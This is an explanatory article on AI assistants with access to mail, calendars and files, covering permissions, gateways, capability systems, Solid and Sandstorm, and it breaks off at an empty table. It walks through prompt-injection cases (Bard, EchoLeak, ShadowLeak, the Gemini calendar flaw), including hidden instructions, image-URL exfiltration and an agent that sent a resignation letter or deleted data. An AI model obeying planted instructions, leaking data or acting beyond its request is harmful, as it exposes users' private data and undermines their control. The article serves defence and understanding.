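# AI assistants connected to personal data stores: permissions, gateways and the risks of open access

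## What it means to connect an AI assistant to personal data

An AI assistant connected to personal data is a program, built around a large language model, that can read a person's mail, files, calendar or accounts and use them on that person's behalf. It can find an invoice, move a meeting, fill in a form or pay a bill. Meta released one such assistant, Muse, in September 2026, and it quickly became the most downloaded product in Apple's App Store, according to CBS News' *Should you trust personal AI agents with your money and data?*, published the following month. The entrepreneur Chris Franco told CBS News that he lets Muse and other assistants go through his Gmail inbox, sort his receipts into a spreadsheet and look for subscriptions to cancel. In ten minutes, they found a few he no longer used. Hed Kovetz, a cybersecurity expert, said he would love that kind of help but doesn't trust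 any product on sale with his email, bank details or health records, because somebody might trick the assistant or it might go beyond what he asked.

Both men are talking about the same access, which lets an assistant find a forgotten subscription or email a friend, but also lets it find a bank statement or email a stranger.

### The parts of the system

A language model by itself only takes in and produces text, so it relies on the software around it, called the harness, to open a mailbox. The harness assembles the model's input from the user's request and whatever else the task needs. The model can then produce a tool call, which is a structured request to run a named operation with given arguments, such as "search mail" with an airline's name. The harness runs the operation and adds the result to the input, and the model produces another tool call or a final answer. A model and harness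 running this loop to complete a task make up an agent.

The user's request, the emails and the web pages all end up in one continuous text, which is where much of the trouble starts. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) describes the harness as gluing everything into a single sequence of tokens, the word fragments that models process.

To act in an account, the harness needs a credential, which is any secret that lets its holder use the account, such as a password, an API key or an access token. A model that has read a password can repeat it, so some systems keep credentials where the model can't read them. Willison described in February 2026 how Deno Sandbox, a hosted environment for running code, gives the code inside only a placeholder. A proxy outside the sandbox swaps in the real key when a request leaves for an approved address. *Introducing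 Muse* (Meta, 2026) describes a similar arrangement, in which Muse can use stored passwords without seeing them. These arrangements protect the credential, but the agent can still misuse the account.

A person's data may stay scattered across the services that hold it, or the person may gather it in a personal data store, which is storage that they control and that applications can access only with permission. A personal cloud also runs applications and connects to outside services for its owner. Muse's dedicated cloud computer, which houses the agent, the user's data and the credentials together, is laid out roughly like a personal cloud, though Meta runs it.

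A gateway is a program that an agent's requests must pass through, and it can allow, change, log or refuse them. Muse's gateway, Sentinel, runs on the same machine as Muse but separately from it. Nothing Muse does reaches the internet without Sentinel's approval, and Sentinel asks the user for permission when needed. Sentinel is itself an agent, while other gateways apply fixed rules.

With all the parts in place, a request travels like this:

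```
user    -- request   --> harness --> model
model   -- tool call --> harness --> gateway --> airline
airline -- reply     --> gateway --> harness --> model
model   -- answer    --> harness --> user
```

The two middle lines repeat as often as the task requires. The model produces text and the harness acts on it, so the model never contacts the airline's website directly.

### Checking in for a flight

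*An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* (Stanley, Verma and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to check in for an upcoming flight and then, in a separate request, to email the confirmation to a friend. The example is useful because these are ordinary requests.

The assistant has to read the booking email for the reference number, and find the user's date of birth, passport number and perhaps a frequent-flyer number. Later it has to read the airline's confirmation and look up the friend's address. It has to write in two places, the airline's check-in form and the user's outgoing mail. By the end, four parties have received something:

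| Who | What reaches them |
|---|---|
| The airline | Name, booking reference, date of birth, passport number |
| The company running the model | The requests, plus every email, document and reply that the harness puts into the model's input |
| The email provider | The message to the friend, with the confirmation in it |
| The friend | The confirmation, and whatever the airline printed on it |

In the last row, if the airline's confirmation repeats the passport number, the friend receives that too. The user agreed to share the passport number with the airline and the confirmation with the friend, but never agreed to share the passport number with the friend. Stanley and colleagues point out that a permission system that doesn't inspect the confirmation's contents leaves it entirely to the user to notice this problem.

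What a tool call discloses also depends on the operation. Saving a file to cloud storage reveals it to the storage company, while emailing it reveals it to the email provider and the recipient. The company running the model is an outside party too, though users may forget this because they never name it as a recipient.

### Prompt injection

The inbox might also contain a message from a stranger, addressed to the assistant, saying that the owner wants all password-reset emails forwarded to a certain address and then deleted. Willison uses such a message to illustrate prompt injection, in which text placed in material that a model reads makes the model follow an attacker's instructions. The attack can work even if the user does nothing wrong and never opens the email, because the assistant may read it while looking for the booking. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*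 (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Barracuda found phishing emails built to manipulate AI assistants as well as people.

Willison distinguishes prompt injection from jailbreaking, in which the users themselves get a model to produce something it should refuse. Prompt injection harms the user, while a jailbreak mostly embarrasses the vendor.

Older technology had a version of the same weakness. Telephone networks once carried control signals and voices on one line, so a caller who whistled the right tone could command the switch. *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (Schneier, 2024) recounts that moving the commands to a separate channel fixed this. Databases were vulnerable to SQL injection, in which an attacker types a command into a form field that should hold a name. Programmers can prevent this by marking the field's contents as data, which the database engine then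 never executes.

Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection because both mix trusted and untrusted text. David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that the comparison misleads people about the remedy. A programmer can enforce the separation between data and instructions in a database because the engine handles them differently, but a language model uses all of its input in the same way, to predict the next token. David C prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy", a privileged helper that someone without those privileges can talk into using them.

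Developers build harnesses that label each stretch of input as the user's words, a tool's output or the model's own reasoning, and they train models to take information from tool output but never commands. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested how well models register these labels internally. They wrapped identical passages of web text in each label and trained a simple classifier to recognise the label from the model's internal activity. Because the words were the same under every label, the classifier could learn only the label's effect. They then gave the model text that sounded like a user but was labelled as tool output, and the classifier mostly identified it as user text, which showed that style had overridden the label. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where this confusion was weakest to 70% where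 it was strongest.

If they are right, a model that resists an injection has often recognised a familiar kind of attack without working out who is speaking, so unfamiliar wording may still get through. Training has still made successful attacks rarer. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analysed a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. Some attempts succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% to 8.5%. Real attackers should do worse on a single try, because the contestants could read the conversation so far and knew exactly which action to trigger. But most scenarios also required the agent's final reply to show no trace of the attack, and thousands of attempts met that condition.

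Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, relays July figures for newer models. Attackers with 15 tries succeeded 2.0% of the time against Claude Opus 5 and 20.0% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. A single try against Sol worked only 3.1% of the time, so repeated attempts make success much more likely, and sending another email takes almost no effort. In August Willison discussed a test commissioned by Anthropic in which none of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in its coding tool. He wrote that he would love to believe the result but wanted independent confirmation.

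Willison argues against treating such numbers as ordinary failure rates. He calls 99% a failing grade in security because an attacker will look for the remaining 1%. In June he made a similar point about an assistant that had withstood some 6,000 public attempts, advising against any system in which one successful injection could do irreversible damage. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) compares prompt injection to scams on the web and describes it as unlikely ever to be fully solved.

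### Attacks, mistakes and what services keep

The flight task can go wrong with no attacker involved. The model may pick the wrong Anna from the address book or paste the passport number into the email. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) describes how an agent used by Summer Yue, who works at Meta, deleted data after she gave it access to her email, even though nobody had tricked it. The agent ran on the open-source assistant OpenClaw.

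Even when the assistant does exactly what the user asked, a company that receives the data can cause harm later. The airline has the passport number and may keep it for years, lose it in a breach or use it for something else. The company behind the assistant is even better placed to misuse the data. Meta's policy bars the company from looking at users' Muse data, but at launch nothing technical prevented it, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Launches Muse AI Agent to Run Errands, Book Travel, and Shop*. Meta has announced a version, due later in 2026, that encrypts everything with a key only the user holds. Privacy International's *Do early steps into agentic AI respect our needs for privacy* also raises the concern that assistants will generate data about people that no service held before, and store it where those people can't reach it.

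These failures need different remedies. A gateway that checks where the passport number is going can stop both a hijacked agent and one that makes a mistake, because the check doesn't depend on why the agent is sending the number. But it can't stop an airline from misusing a number the user meant to share, and the only technical protection against that is to send the airline less data.

### Confidentiality and integrity

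Security engineers distinguish confidentiality, which concerns who learns the data, from integrity, which concerns what gets changed. OpenAI's post on Atlas, its web browser with a built-in agent, describes an example of each. In a hypothetical case, a malicious email makes the agent forward the user's tax documents to an attacker, which is a loss of confidentiality. In a demonstration that OpenAI ran, the user asked for an out-of-office reply, but the agent came across a planted email and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. This was a serious loss of integrity, even though no secret leaked. In a less conspicuous scenario from the competition, the injected text told the agent to mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary, so that the user would miss the date.

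In the flight example, a stranger who obtains the passport number has breached confidentiality. An assistant that enters the wrong passport number, gives up the user's seat or deletes the booking email has damaged integrity. A defence against one kind of harm may do little to prevent the other. Stanley and colleagues' system guarantees that private data goes only to parties the user has approved, but they state that it does not protect integrity. An injected instruction could still make the agent do something the user didn't ask for, as long as no private data went to an unapproved party.

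### The lethal trifecta

An AI agent is vulnerable to data theft if it has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally, a combination Willison calls the "lethal trifecta". An attacker can hide instructions in the untrusted content for the agent to retrieve the private data and send it out.

The flight assistant has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can send data out. The private data are the mailbox, the date of birth and the passport number. The untrusted content includes the airline's web pages and the email in that same mailbox, since anyone who knows the address can write to it. The assistant can send data out by email or through any web request, because an agent can put stolen text in the address of a page or an image and then load it. A single email tool that both reads and sends is enough to provide all three capabilities.

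Taking away any one of them breaks the attack, and in this case it breaks the task as well.

Without access to private data, the assistant can compare fares or explain the baggage rules, but the user has to check in themselves. If it cannot read untrusted content, it cannot search the inbox. The user could paste in the booking reference, but the airline's reply would still be untrusted content from outside. David C repeats a rule from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model should drop to the privileges of any party whose information it processes. Under that rule, an assistant that has just read a stranger's email would have only a stranger's rights, so it would not be allowed to check the user in.

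Without a way to send, the assistant can still fill in the form and draft the email, but the user has to submit and send them. Willison considers sending by far the easiest of the three to restrict without making the assistant much less useful, partly because a restriction can be narrow. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, which reached ordinary ChatGPT accounts in June 2026, limits the network requests that could carry data to an attacker. It does not stop injected text from reaching the model or distorting an answer, and OpenAI's security chief recommends it only for people at elevated risk because it disables some functions. For the flight, a gateway could let the agent submit data only to the airline's check-in page and write only to the friend's address. A stranger's request for the passport number would then fail, but the confirmation with the number printed on it would still reach the friend.

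The trifecta also covers only theft. The resignation letter required only a planted email and permission to send, with no private data. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) uses a broader test, in which an attacker needs a source, meaning a way to influence the agent, and a sink, meaning an ability that becomes dangerous in the wrong circumstances. The ability to delete the booking email is a sink even when nothing can leave the machine. OpenAI advises treating the agent like a customer-service worker who can issue refunds and whom some customers will lie to. The employer trains the worker to spot lies and also limits the refunds the worker can issue.

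## Personal data stores and app permissions before language models (1988–2022)

The computer security idea behind David C's "inherently confusable deputy" began with a lost billing file. Norm Hardy tells the story in *The Confused Deputy* (1988) and dates the events to about 1977. Hardy worked with Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

### The compiler and the billing file

Tymshare's customers used a common compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run. It was stored in a directory called SYSX. A customer could give it the name of a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics on which language features people used and wrote them to STAT, a file in SYSX. To allow this, the engineers gave the compiler a licence to write to any file in SYSX.

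The billing records were in SYSX too, in a file called BILL. A customer learned the name and entered it as the file for the debugging output. When the compiler tried to open BILL for writing, the operating system allowed it because the compiler had its licence, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

The operating system had performed every check correctly. It checked the permissions of the program making the request, and the compiler did have permission to write in SYSX. But the compiler acted for Tymshare when it wrote statistics and for the customer when it wrote debugging output. It held authority from both and had no way to specify to the operating system which one applied to a given write. Checking the customer's rights instead would have protected BILL but broken the statistics, because customers had no right to write to STAT.

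Hardy considers the obvious fixes. The compiler could refuse file names in SYSX, but some people had a legitimate reason to put output there, and the directory didn't have that name when the programmers wrote the code. It could refuse BILL by name, but SYSX held other sensitive files, and somebody would have to update the compiler whenever a new one appeared. The engineers did add a command that let a program "switch hats", declaring whether it was using its own authority or the customer's. That solved the problem for the billing file, but other programs needed more than two hats, and some kinds of authority had nothing to do with files. When Hardy last wrote out the conditions for opening a file, they contained fourteen "ands" and "ors".

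An AI assistant that holds the key to a mailbox is in the same position as the compiler. If the key is valid, the mail server returns the password-reset emails, whether the request originated with the owner or with a stranger's message in the inbox.

### Capabilities and the powerbox

Hardy's solution was the capability, an unforgeable reference to one resource that also carries the right to use it in stated ways. The compiler already holds a capability for STAT. Instead of typing a file name, the customer passes the compiler a capability for the file that should receive the debugging output. Anyone can type the name BILL, but a customer who has never received a capability for BILL cannot pass one to the compiler. The compiler writes the statistics with one capability and the debugging output with the other, so the operating system no longer has to work out whom the compiler is acting for.

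Hardy and his colleagues had worried that capability references would fill the computer's storage. But KeyKOS, the system they built on them, was usually smaller than an equivalent system based on access lists, because capabilities replaced many other mechanisms.

The compiler is safe under this scheme partly because its code always uses the customer's capability for the customer's output. Nothing guarantees that a language model will use each capability only for its intended purpose. If it holds one capability for the user's tax folder and another for sending email, a planted message may still cause it to email out the tax files. Capabilities do guarantee that the model can't access anything it holds no capability for.

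Someone has to grant programs their capabilities, and few people want to do this by hand. *The Powerbox*, a wiki entry by NowhereMan (2006), describes a way to do it with almost no extra work. A program starts with access only to what it needs to run, such as its own libraries. When the user wants to open a document, the system, not the program, draws the file chooser, and picking a file gives the program a capability for that file. The user was going to pick a file anyway, so there is no extra security question. The entry links to several systems that had already tried this, including CapDesk, Plash and Polaris (for Windows XP).

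For the flight check-in, a powerbox would let the user select the booking email, and the assistant would receive only that message from the mailbox. An attacker's email would never reach the assistant. But the user would have to find the booking email first, and finding it is a good part of what people want an assistant to do.

### Permission lists on phones

On Android phones in 2011, by contrast, anyone installing an app from Google's store first saw a list of all the permissions it requested and could accept them all or cancel. One version of Android defined 134 permissions. In *Android Permissions* (2012), Felt, Ha and colleagues tested whether people noticed and understood these lists.

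The researchers ran two studies. The first surveyed 308 Android users, recruited through advertisements inside Android apps, and included three multiple-choice questions about what particular permissions allow. In the second, 25 people used their own phones in a coffee shop. The researchers introduced themselves as computer science students and did not mention security. They asked each person to find and install a coupon app and, once the person had passed the permissions page, asked what had been on it. Later they asked participants to explain the permissions of an app they already used.

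| | Survey | Coffee-shop study |
|---|---|---|
| Looked at permissions when installing | 17.5%, by their own account | 17%, as observed |
| Didn't know the list was there | Not measured | 42% |
| Understanding | 2.6% got all three questions right | On average, 39% of a person's explanations were correct |
| Had rejected an app over its permissions | 57% said so | 20% could give details |

The scoring was strict, since respondents had to tick every correct option and no wrong ones. About half of the survey answers were at least partly correct. In the coffee-shop sample, only 24 people were counted for attention, so the true share who look at permissions could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 37%. But two groups recruited in different ways produced nearly the same figure, and strict scoring is hard to blame for answers from people who said they had never noticed the permissions.

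Android listed the permission to make phone calls under the heading "Services that cost you money", and almost as many people thought it let the app charge their credit card as knew it let the app place calls. When the researchers asked whether a familiar app could send text messages without the owner knowing, 9 of the 25 participants answered correctly, no better than guessing. One person who got it wrong had some experience writing Android apps. A person can tell that an app can't send texts only if they know that a separate permission for texting exists and notice that it's missing from the list.

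Three participants said they used to read the permissions but had stopped. About 90% of apps displayed permissions, so the warning was little help in deciding which apps to worry about.

Google changed Android in 2015 so that apps ask for sensitive permissions while running. That gives the request some context, but Felt and colleagues had already noted that people click through dialogs that interrupt a task. They also advised against letting users decide on each permission separately until users understood permissions better. They thought a solution might be to avoid dialogs and build the grant into something the user is already doing, as a powerbox does.

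### Sending the question to the data

Sometimes a service needs only a conclusion drawn from a file, not the file itself. *openPDS* (de Montjoye, Shmueli and colleagues at MIT, 2014) proposed a personal data store for metadata, the records that phones and online services generate about where people go and what they do. Removing names from such records gives weak protection. A year earlier, de Montjoye had used the records of 1.5 million phone users to show that four approximate places and times were enough to single out 95% of them.

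In the part of the design called SafeAnswers, a service sends its question to the store as code. The store runs the code on the raw data and returns only the answer, not the records. This replaces the hard problem of anonymizing a detailed record with the more manageable one of running untrusted code safely and controlling what it outputs.

De Montjoye's own example was the music service Pandora, in remarks carried by infoDOCKET's *Privacy Researchers at MIT Developing System That Allows Users to Pick and Choose the Data They Share on Web Apps* (2014). Suppose the store holds 2,000 plays from the last three months, each with a song, a time and a place. Normally Pandora would collect that history and work out the listener's tastes on its own computers. With SafeAnswers, it sends the store a short program that counts the plays by genre and reports the top three. The store runs it and returns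 "jazz, folk, soul". Pandora can then choose the next song without learning which songs the listener played, or when and where.

Short answers can still reveal a lot. "Was this person at the cancer clinic on Tuesday afternoon?" can be answered in one word, and a service that asks where someone was in each hour of a week can reconstruct the person's whole week from 168 short answers. The store therefore also has to check which questions are acceptable and count how many are asked. Some tasks need the data itself, as when an airline requires a passport number.

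### Solid

Solid, a project that World Wide Web inventor Tim Berners-Lee started at MIT in the mid-2010s, lets applications read the data itself and focuses on who may read which part. For example, a user might let an expenses app read her receipts.

1. Maria gets a pod, Solid's name for a personal data store, from a hosting company or runs one herself. Every file and folder in it has its own web address.
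2. She has an identity called a WebID, which is a web address leading to a short profile. The profile names the identity provider that can vouch for her. That provider needn't be the company that hosts her pod.
3. An access rule covers each file or folder. The rule lists who may read it, add to it, change it or edit the rule itself. A file without its own rule takes the one from its folder.
4. Maria opens the expenses app, which sends her to her identity provider to log in. The provider gives the app a token stating who she is and which app she is using. The app never sees her password.
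5. The app asks the pod for the receipts folder and presents the token. The pod's server checks the token, looks up the folder's rule and either returns the receipts or refuses.
6. To withdraw access, Maria changes the rule. The app's next request fails, though it keeps any receipts it has already copied.

The weak point is between steps 3 and 5. In Web Access Control, the older of Solid's two rule languages, rules mainly name people. If a rule lets Maria read her health records and doesn't specify which apps she may use, an expenses app acting as Maria can read them too, because the server identifies the requester as Maria. This is one answer to the exercise Hardy set his readers, which was to show that access lists don't solve the compiler's problem.

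Solid's developers have worked on this gap. The newer rule language, Access Control Policy, can name the app as well as the person, so a rule can let Maria read her receipts through the expenses app without giving the app access to anything else. Inrupt, a company that Berners-Lee co-founded, added a formal request in which the app states which files it wants, what it wants to do with them, for what purpose and until when. Maria approves or refuses on a page outside the app's control, and she can revoke the grant before it expires. The request is much more precise than Android's list, but it is also longer, and the Android results give reason to doubt that Maria will read it.

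### Sandstorm

Solid apps run wherever their developers host them. Sandstorm, a personal cloud that the programmer Kenton Varda announced in March 2014, runs apps on the user's own server and controls everything that goes in or out of them. The Linux news site LWN described this basic arrangement that year, when the powerbox was still only planned.

Most web apps keep everyone's documents in one database and rely on their own code to decide who sees what. Sandstorm starts a separate copy of the app for every document. Someone with three documents in the text editor Etherpad has three isolated instances, called grains, each with its own storage and database. Under Sandstorm's guidelines, developers should make each grain hold the smallest thing a user might want to share independently, such as one document in a word processor or perhaps an album in a photo app.

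Because a grain holds only one such thing, the platform can handle sharing. Sandstorm puts a proxy in front of every grain, which checks each visitor and turns away anyone the document hasn't been shared with, so the app needs no accounts or passwords. Sandstorm also sends the app the current user's permissions with each request, and the app only has to enforce them (Renshaw and Varda, 2015). The proxy prevents a bug in Etherpad from exposing a document to outsiders, as long as Sandstorm itself is sound. The bug could still let someone with read-only access edit the document, because the app enforces that limit.

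Anyone who has access to a document can give others access without asking the owner. Renshaw and Varda defend this by arguing that people will delegate access whether or not the software allows it, and that obstacles to delegation get in the way of work. The owner can look up who has access and revoke it.

Grains also start with no way to contact the outside world, and they get access through a powerbox that covers more than files. Sandstorm's example is a forum that emails its members about replies. Ordinarily the forum would have a mail server password and a list of addresses, so an attacker who took it over could send spam to anybody. On Sandstorm, the forum requests a way to email a particular member. The platform shows that member a list of their own addresses, which the forum can't see, and the member picks one. The forum receives a capability to send to that address and no other. The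 member could instead pick a grain that posts the messages in a chat room, and the forum couldn't detect the difference.

Sandstorm prompts the user to choose which calendar an app should use, rather than to decide whether the app may access their calendar. People can pick a calendar even if they have no interest in permissions, and their choice gives the app access to that calendar only.

However, a choice in the powerbox can grant more access than it seems to. In the collections app that Sandstorm (2016) introduced, when a user picks a document to add to a shared collection, all of that collection's collaborators can open it. Collections are meant to work this way, but the user has to understand the app to know what the click will do.

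The isolation was also incomplete. Sandstorm's *Security practices* acknowledged in April 2021 that email clients still sent and received mail outside the powerbox, and that app code running in the browser was not fully confined. In May 2025 the volunteers who now run the project warned that in a few apps, a token meant to connect an outside program could also open the grain. The packages for those apps omitted an optional setting that limits what a token can do, and the volunteers decided to stop treating such settings as optional.

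### Why the data stores stayed niche

Sandstorm is the best documented of these failures, largely because Varda has been frank about it. The company raised money from a crowdfunding campaign in 2014 and from investors in 2015, and grew to seven people. Varda (2017) announced in February that it had run out of money. Thousands of people were running the software on their servers, and hundreds of organisations had tried the business version, but almost nobody had bought it. Varda blamed an unfinished product and the team's ignorance of how to sell to large companies. Varda (2024) later reported two sales, for a four-figure sum.

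Most of the team went to the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, and Varda kept Sandstorm going in spare time as an open-source project, but the work became a chore. The software depended on a very old version of a database that Varda couldn't upgrade automatically on users' machines, which blocked other updates. In *Reviving Sandstorm*, Denhardt (2020) tried to restart development. Denhardt began a complete rewrite in late 2022 but died in an accident the following year. Varda handed the project over to its community in January 2024.

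Sandstorm failed to keep the people who tried it, and lack of money doesn't explain why. In *Thoughts on Sandstorm* (2020), a user named Forget complains of unfamiliar concepts, an awkward interface and ugly web addresses. In October 2025 a Hacker News commenter called goku12 argued that Sandstorm's isolation was brilliant but forced developers to make serious changes to existing software before it would run. Varda agreed, saying that the best apps were written for Sandstorm from scratch, often in an afternoon, and that adapting ordinary ones "felt like it defeated the purpose".

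Jacob Weisz, who leads the community project, disagreed. Weisz thought the biggest problem was that Sandstorm had too few of the well-known apps people expected, and that the company should have made adapting them easier. Weisz pointed to a small tool that Denhardt wrote years later, which catches an app's ordinary network requests and turns them into powerbox requests. The tool was inelegant but worked, and Weisz thought Sandstorm should have had it from the start.

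I think most readers of the exchange would agree that Weisz better explains why users stayed away. Varda's point explains why the apps were missing.

The other designs depended on companies that had little reason to cooperate. To use SafeAnswers, Pandora would have had to rewrite its recommendation software to run on other people's machines and give up a listening history it could use for other purposes. A developer who builds on Solid also gives up the central database. Users gain little from a pod until the apps they like can read it. Solid has still continued to develop, and some of its servers now support the Model Context Protocol, the standard that connects AI applications to outside data.

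Varda and Weisz do agree that AI has strengthened the case for Sandstorm's design. Weisz found it easy to adapt apps for the platform with AI tools, and both consider its isolation good for running unchecked code written by a model. Varda has since rebuilt the design at Cloudflare, which released it in 2026 as Cloudflare OS.

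## Assistants gain access to mail and calendars, and the first attacks (2023–2026)

While the makers of personal data stores struggled to attract apps, chatbot companies connected their assistants to accounts that people already had. OpenAI announced plugins for ChatGPT in March 2023. Each plugin described to the model what an outside service could do and how to request it. An early one from the automation company Zapier could work with a user's Gmail. Google added Extensions to its chatbot Bard that September. Bard could then search YouTube, flights and hotels, and read the user's Drive, Docs and Gmail, according to *Hacking Google Bard*, a post on Embrace The Red by the security researcher Johann Rehberger.

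OpenAI retired plugins in 2024. In 2025, both ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude gained connectors, which are standing links to a user's accounts on services such as Gmail and Google Calendar. The user sets up a connector through OAuth, a standard for giving one service access to an account at another without sharing the password. Google and Microsoft could give their own assistants access more easily because they already stored users' mail and files.

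A connector usually gives an assistant access to the whole mailbox, whereas a powerbox would give it only the email the user chose. Google's *How Gemini’s defense-in-depth approach works* describes a user asking Gemini, Bard's successor, why last month's electric bill was $389. Gemini searches old billing emails, downloads the statements, opens the utility's website and runs a script that matches hourly usage to peak prices. It finds that the cause is a heat pump that starts at 4 p.m.

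### Instructions in retrieved text

Early demonstrations of prompt injection mostly involved people typing instructions into a chatbot. Kai Greshake and colleagues showed in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023), which appeared a month before ChatGPT's plugins, that instructions can also arrive in material an application retrieves, so the attacker never has to use the chatbot. They called this indirect prompt injection, and it is the kind that matters for an assistant with access to a mailbox.

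The researchers tried the attack on Microsoft's Bing chatbot and on applications they built around GPT-4. In one test, they put a short instruction in the middle of a Wikipedia article that directed the model to search for a second page, which held the rest of the attack. An attacker using this method would need to add only a little text to a page that people read. In another test, they hid the instructions in Base64, an encoding that looks like random letters and digits, and the model decoded and followed them. A third test sabotaged the chatbot's searches so that its answers ignored the real results, which harms the user without stealing anything. They also hid an instruction in a picture, and it worked on a model that accepts images.

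One of their simulated assistants could read and send email. A planted message made it forward that message to the user's contacts, whose assistants could then forward it too. The demonstrations showed that such attacks were possible, but they didn't measure how often the attacks would work, and several ran on applications that the public didn't use. Bard's Extensions, which the public could use, soon followed.

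### Bard and the shared document

Sandeep Singh of HackerOne, a company that runs programmes for reporting security flaws, credits the Bard finding to Rehberger, Greshake and Joseph Thacker. According to Embrace The Red, Rehberger first asked Bard to summarise YouTube videos containing planted instructions, and Bard followed the instructions. It also followed instructions planted in a Google Doc. Anyone can share a Google Doc with anyone else, so a stranger could use one to get instructions to another person's assistant.

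The planted text contained instructions to copy earlier parts of the conversation into the web address of a picture and include the picture in Bard's answer. When the user's browser requested the picture to display it, the request sent the copied text to whoever ran the server hosting the picture.

Google had anticipated something like this and allowed Bard's page to load images only from google.com addresses. But Willison explains in *Hacking Google Bard* that a Google product called Apps Script lets people run their own programs at script.google.com. A program there could collect the data, because the browser would allow the page to load images from that address.

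Second Thoughts' *Anatomy of a Hack* points out that the demonstration leaked the content of the user's chat session, not the whole mailbox. The leak would have included any email that Bard had already quoted in the conversation. Google told the researchers that it had fixed the problem.

### Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions from their organisation's mail, documents and chats. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an attack that Rehberger found in February 2024. A phishing email could make Copilot search the user's inbox for sensitive information and hide what it found in a link, using characters the user couldn't see. The attacker received the data only if the user clicked the link, and Microsoft fixed the flaw that July. Amazon, whose business assistant could also leak data through links, stopped displaying clickable links.

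EchoLeak, which Aim Security discovered in 2025, removed the need for a click. The attacker sent an employee an email, which the employee didn't have to open. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot could retrieve the email along with other material that seemed relevant. The text planted in the email then made Copilot gather data from outside the email and encode it in a web request that the attacker could observe.

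According to the case study *EchoLeak* (2025), the email got past a classifier that Microsoft had trained to recognise injections, and the outgoing address took a form that Microsoft's link filter missed. The page's security policy should still have blocked the request, but it allowed requests to a Microsoft Teams address that would pass them on. Bard had the same problem, since a list of allowed addresses gives little protection if one of them relays data for strangers.

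According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Microsoft scored the flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. In both records, an attacker needed no account in the organisation and no action by the user. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and said it knew of no customers attacked through it.

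### ChatGPT's research agent

Deep Research, a ChatGPT mode that OpenAI launched in February 2025, searches hundreds of online sources and compiles a report. Users who connected Gmail could have it use their emails as sources too. The security company Radware found a flaw, which it named ShadowLeak, that allowed a single email to make Deep Research leak data from the user's inbox.

The email hid its instructions in tiny or white-on-white type, so a person who opened it would not notice them, but the agent would still read them. Radware's *ShadowLeak* describes how the agent looked for sensitive data in the mailbox and sent it to the attacker by visiting a web address that contained the data. In the Bard attack, the victim's browser had made the request, but here it came from OpenAI's own servers, so a company that monitored its employees' computers and network would have seen nothing unusual.

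Radware calls this a "zero-click" attack. The user still had to start a research task with Gmail connected and the web in use (Infosecurity Magazine, *Zero-Click Vulnerability in ChatGPT's Agent Enables Silent Gmail Data Theft*), but that is normal use of the product. Radware reported the flaw in June 2025. OpenAI fixed it in early August and confirmed the fix in September, and Radware published its findings on 18 September. No public evidence links the flaw to real victims.

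### Gemini and the calendar invitation

In January 2026, Miggo Security, another security company, reported a flaw in Gemini that attackers could exploit without an email or a web address. Gemini reads the titles, descriptions, attendees and times of Google Calendar events to answer questions about the user's day, according to SiliconANGLE's *Indirect prompt injection in Google Gemini enabled unauthorized access to meeting data* (2026). Anyone can send a calendar invitation and write its description.

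Miggo's researchers put instructions in the description of a calendar invite. The instructions had no effect until the user asked Gemini about their schedule. Gemini then summarised the user's private meetings and wrote the summary into a new calendar event, as Android Authority's *This Gemini Calendar trick turns a simple invite into a privacy nightmare* (2026) describes. The attacker could read the summary if the calendar's sharing settings let them see the new event. Miggo's head of research, Liad Eliyahu, told The Hacker News (2026) that the flaw also allowed an attacker to create deceptive events. This compromises the calendar's integrity, because a user might attend a meeting that the attacker invented.

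Google added protections after Miggo notified it. Rules about links and images would not have stopped the attack, because the data stayed within Google's calendar, moving from events the attacker couldn't see to one the attacker could.

### The four cases side by side

| | Bard Extensions (2023) | EchoLeak, Microsoft 365 Copilot (2025) | ShadowLeak, ChatGPT Deep Research (2025) | Gemini calendar flaw (2026) |
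|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where the text entered | Shared Google Doc | Email | Email with invisible text | Description in a calendar invitation |
| What the assistant could read | The conversation, Gmail, Drive and Docs | Organisational content available to the employee | Gmail and the web | The user's calendar, including private meetings |
| How data could leave | Image request to a program on a Google address | Automatic request through a trusted Microsoft address | Web request from OpenAI's servers | New calendar event |
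| What the user did | Asked Bard about the document | Asked Copilot a question | Started a research task | Asked about the schedule |
| Vendor's response | Google reported a fix | Microsoft fixed its hosted service | OpenAI fixed it within about two months | Google added protections |
| Known harm to real users | None reported | Microsoft knew of none | None reported | None reported |

The last row is less reassuring than it looks. Security researchers found all four flaws and told the vendors, so the cases come from people who had no wish to exploit them. ShadowLeak would have left no trace of the theft on a victim's devices, and only OpenAI could have searched for one. The phishing emails that Barracuda found show that real attackers do at least try such attacks.

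Each assistant had all three elements of the lethal trifecta. Each vendor could close the route that researchers had shown it, but closing new routes before anyone demonstrates them is harder. Google now combines classifiers and checks in the model with fixed rules about which addresses Gemini may open because, it says, no detector catches every injection attempt. It therefore still matters how often the model itself follows injected instructions.

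### How well models resist injection now

Developers publish test results in system cards, documents that accompany a new model and describe its safety testing. The latest figures are far better than those of a year ago, but the tests differ in how many tries the attacker gets and whether the attacker can learn from failure. Both factors strongly affect the results.

| Model and month | Attacks | Tries | Success rate |
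|---|---|---|---|
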